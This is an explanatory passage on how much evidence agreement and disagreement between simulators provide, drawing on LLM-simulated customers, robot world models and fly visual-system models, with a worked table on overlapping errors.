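These measurements come from questions with known answers, so the exact figures don't carry over to simulations. But the same kinds of language model play customers in simulations, and most of the general-purpose ones that Zhou and colleagues tested erred in the same direction, making the agent look better than it did with people. When one model plays both agent and customer, the agent may also understand an oddly phrased request only because the same model wrote it.

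Video models share errors too, such as showing a gripper lift objects it missed, or making objects in the same scene behave too similarly. When two models agree because they share an error, their agreement is not evidence about real objects.

Running one model many times provides even less independence. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model of the fly's visual system, all using the same connectome. If that connectome had the wrong sign for one type of connection, all 50 versions would share the mistake.

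### When agreement carries weight

Agreement is stronger evidence when the simulators were built from different data and work in different ways. A physics simulator with friction measured on a laboratory's own table and a world model trained on videos from other laboratories are likely to fail for different reasons. DreamTrue and RoboTwin 2.0 are less independent, because DreamTrue was trained partly on RoboTwin's recordings. The low estimates of firing rates in the cortex are only partly independent, because two relied on the Blue Brain model and only Olshausen and Field's did not.

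Different construction is only a reason to expect different errors. A better guide is whether the simulators have disagreed when one of them was wrong. Suppose a laboratory has recordings of 100 successful and 100 failed robot trials. Each of two world models shows success in 90 of the real successes and 20 of the real failures, and both show success in 81 of the real successes. The value of their agreement depends on how many failures fool both models:

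| | Real failures that both show as successes | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| One world model alone | – | 4.5 |
| Two models with independent errors | 4 | 20 |
| Two models with overlapping errors | 12 | 6.8 |

In the last row, the second model adds little. The laboratory can find out which row applies, and so how much evidence the agreement provides, only by comparing the models with real trials. Those trials also have to resemble the new use, because two models that make different mistakes with cups may make the same mistake with cloth if neither was trained on cloth.

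### What disagreement adds

Even when agreement between simulators isn't useful, disagreement can show that at least one of them is wrong, without any ground truth. If two simulators give different numbers for the same quantity, at least one must be off by at least half the difference. In *Lost in Simulation*, changing the simulated customer moved the same agent's success rate by about nine points. Whatever the true rate for a given group of customers, at least one of the two figures must therefore be off by about 4.5 points or more. The difference doesn't limit how large the error could be, because both figures could be far too high.

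Disagreement doesn't show which simulator is wrong, and it may be only weak evidence that the majority is wrong. In Kohli's study, at least one model disagreed on 90 percent of the questions that the panel got wrong, but also on 60 percent of those it got right. Disagreement is more useful for deciding what to measure next. The fly models disagreed about the T4c cell, for example, so a recording from it would rule out many of them. A robotics team with time for only 20 real trials could run them on the tasks where its world models disagree most. Those trials would not, however, be the random sample that a correction requires.

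A simulator can also contradict itself. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If two models answer yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake, and researchers can detect it without an answer key. After adjusting for some models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that up to 37 percent of the claims two models both accepted were false. This check alone could prove that at least 11 percent were false. The check misses consistent errors, such as when two models both say sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and not smaller.

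A similar check could work for robot world models. Someone could swap left and right in the starting image and the robot's actions, then run the model again. If a cup falls over in only one version, at least one prediction is wrong, unless the cup was so close to tipping that a tiny difference could decide the outcome. A model that passed could still make the same mistake in both versions.
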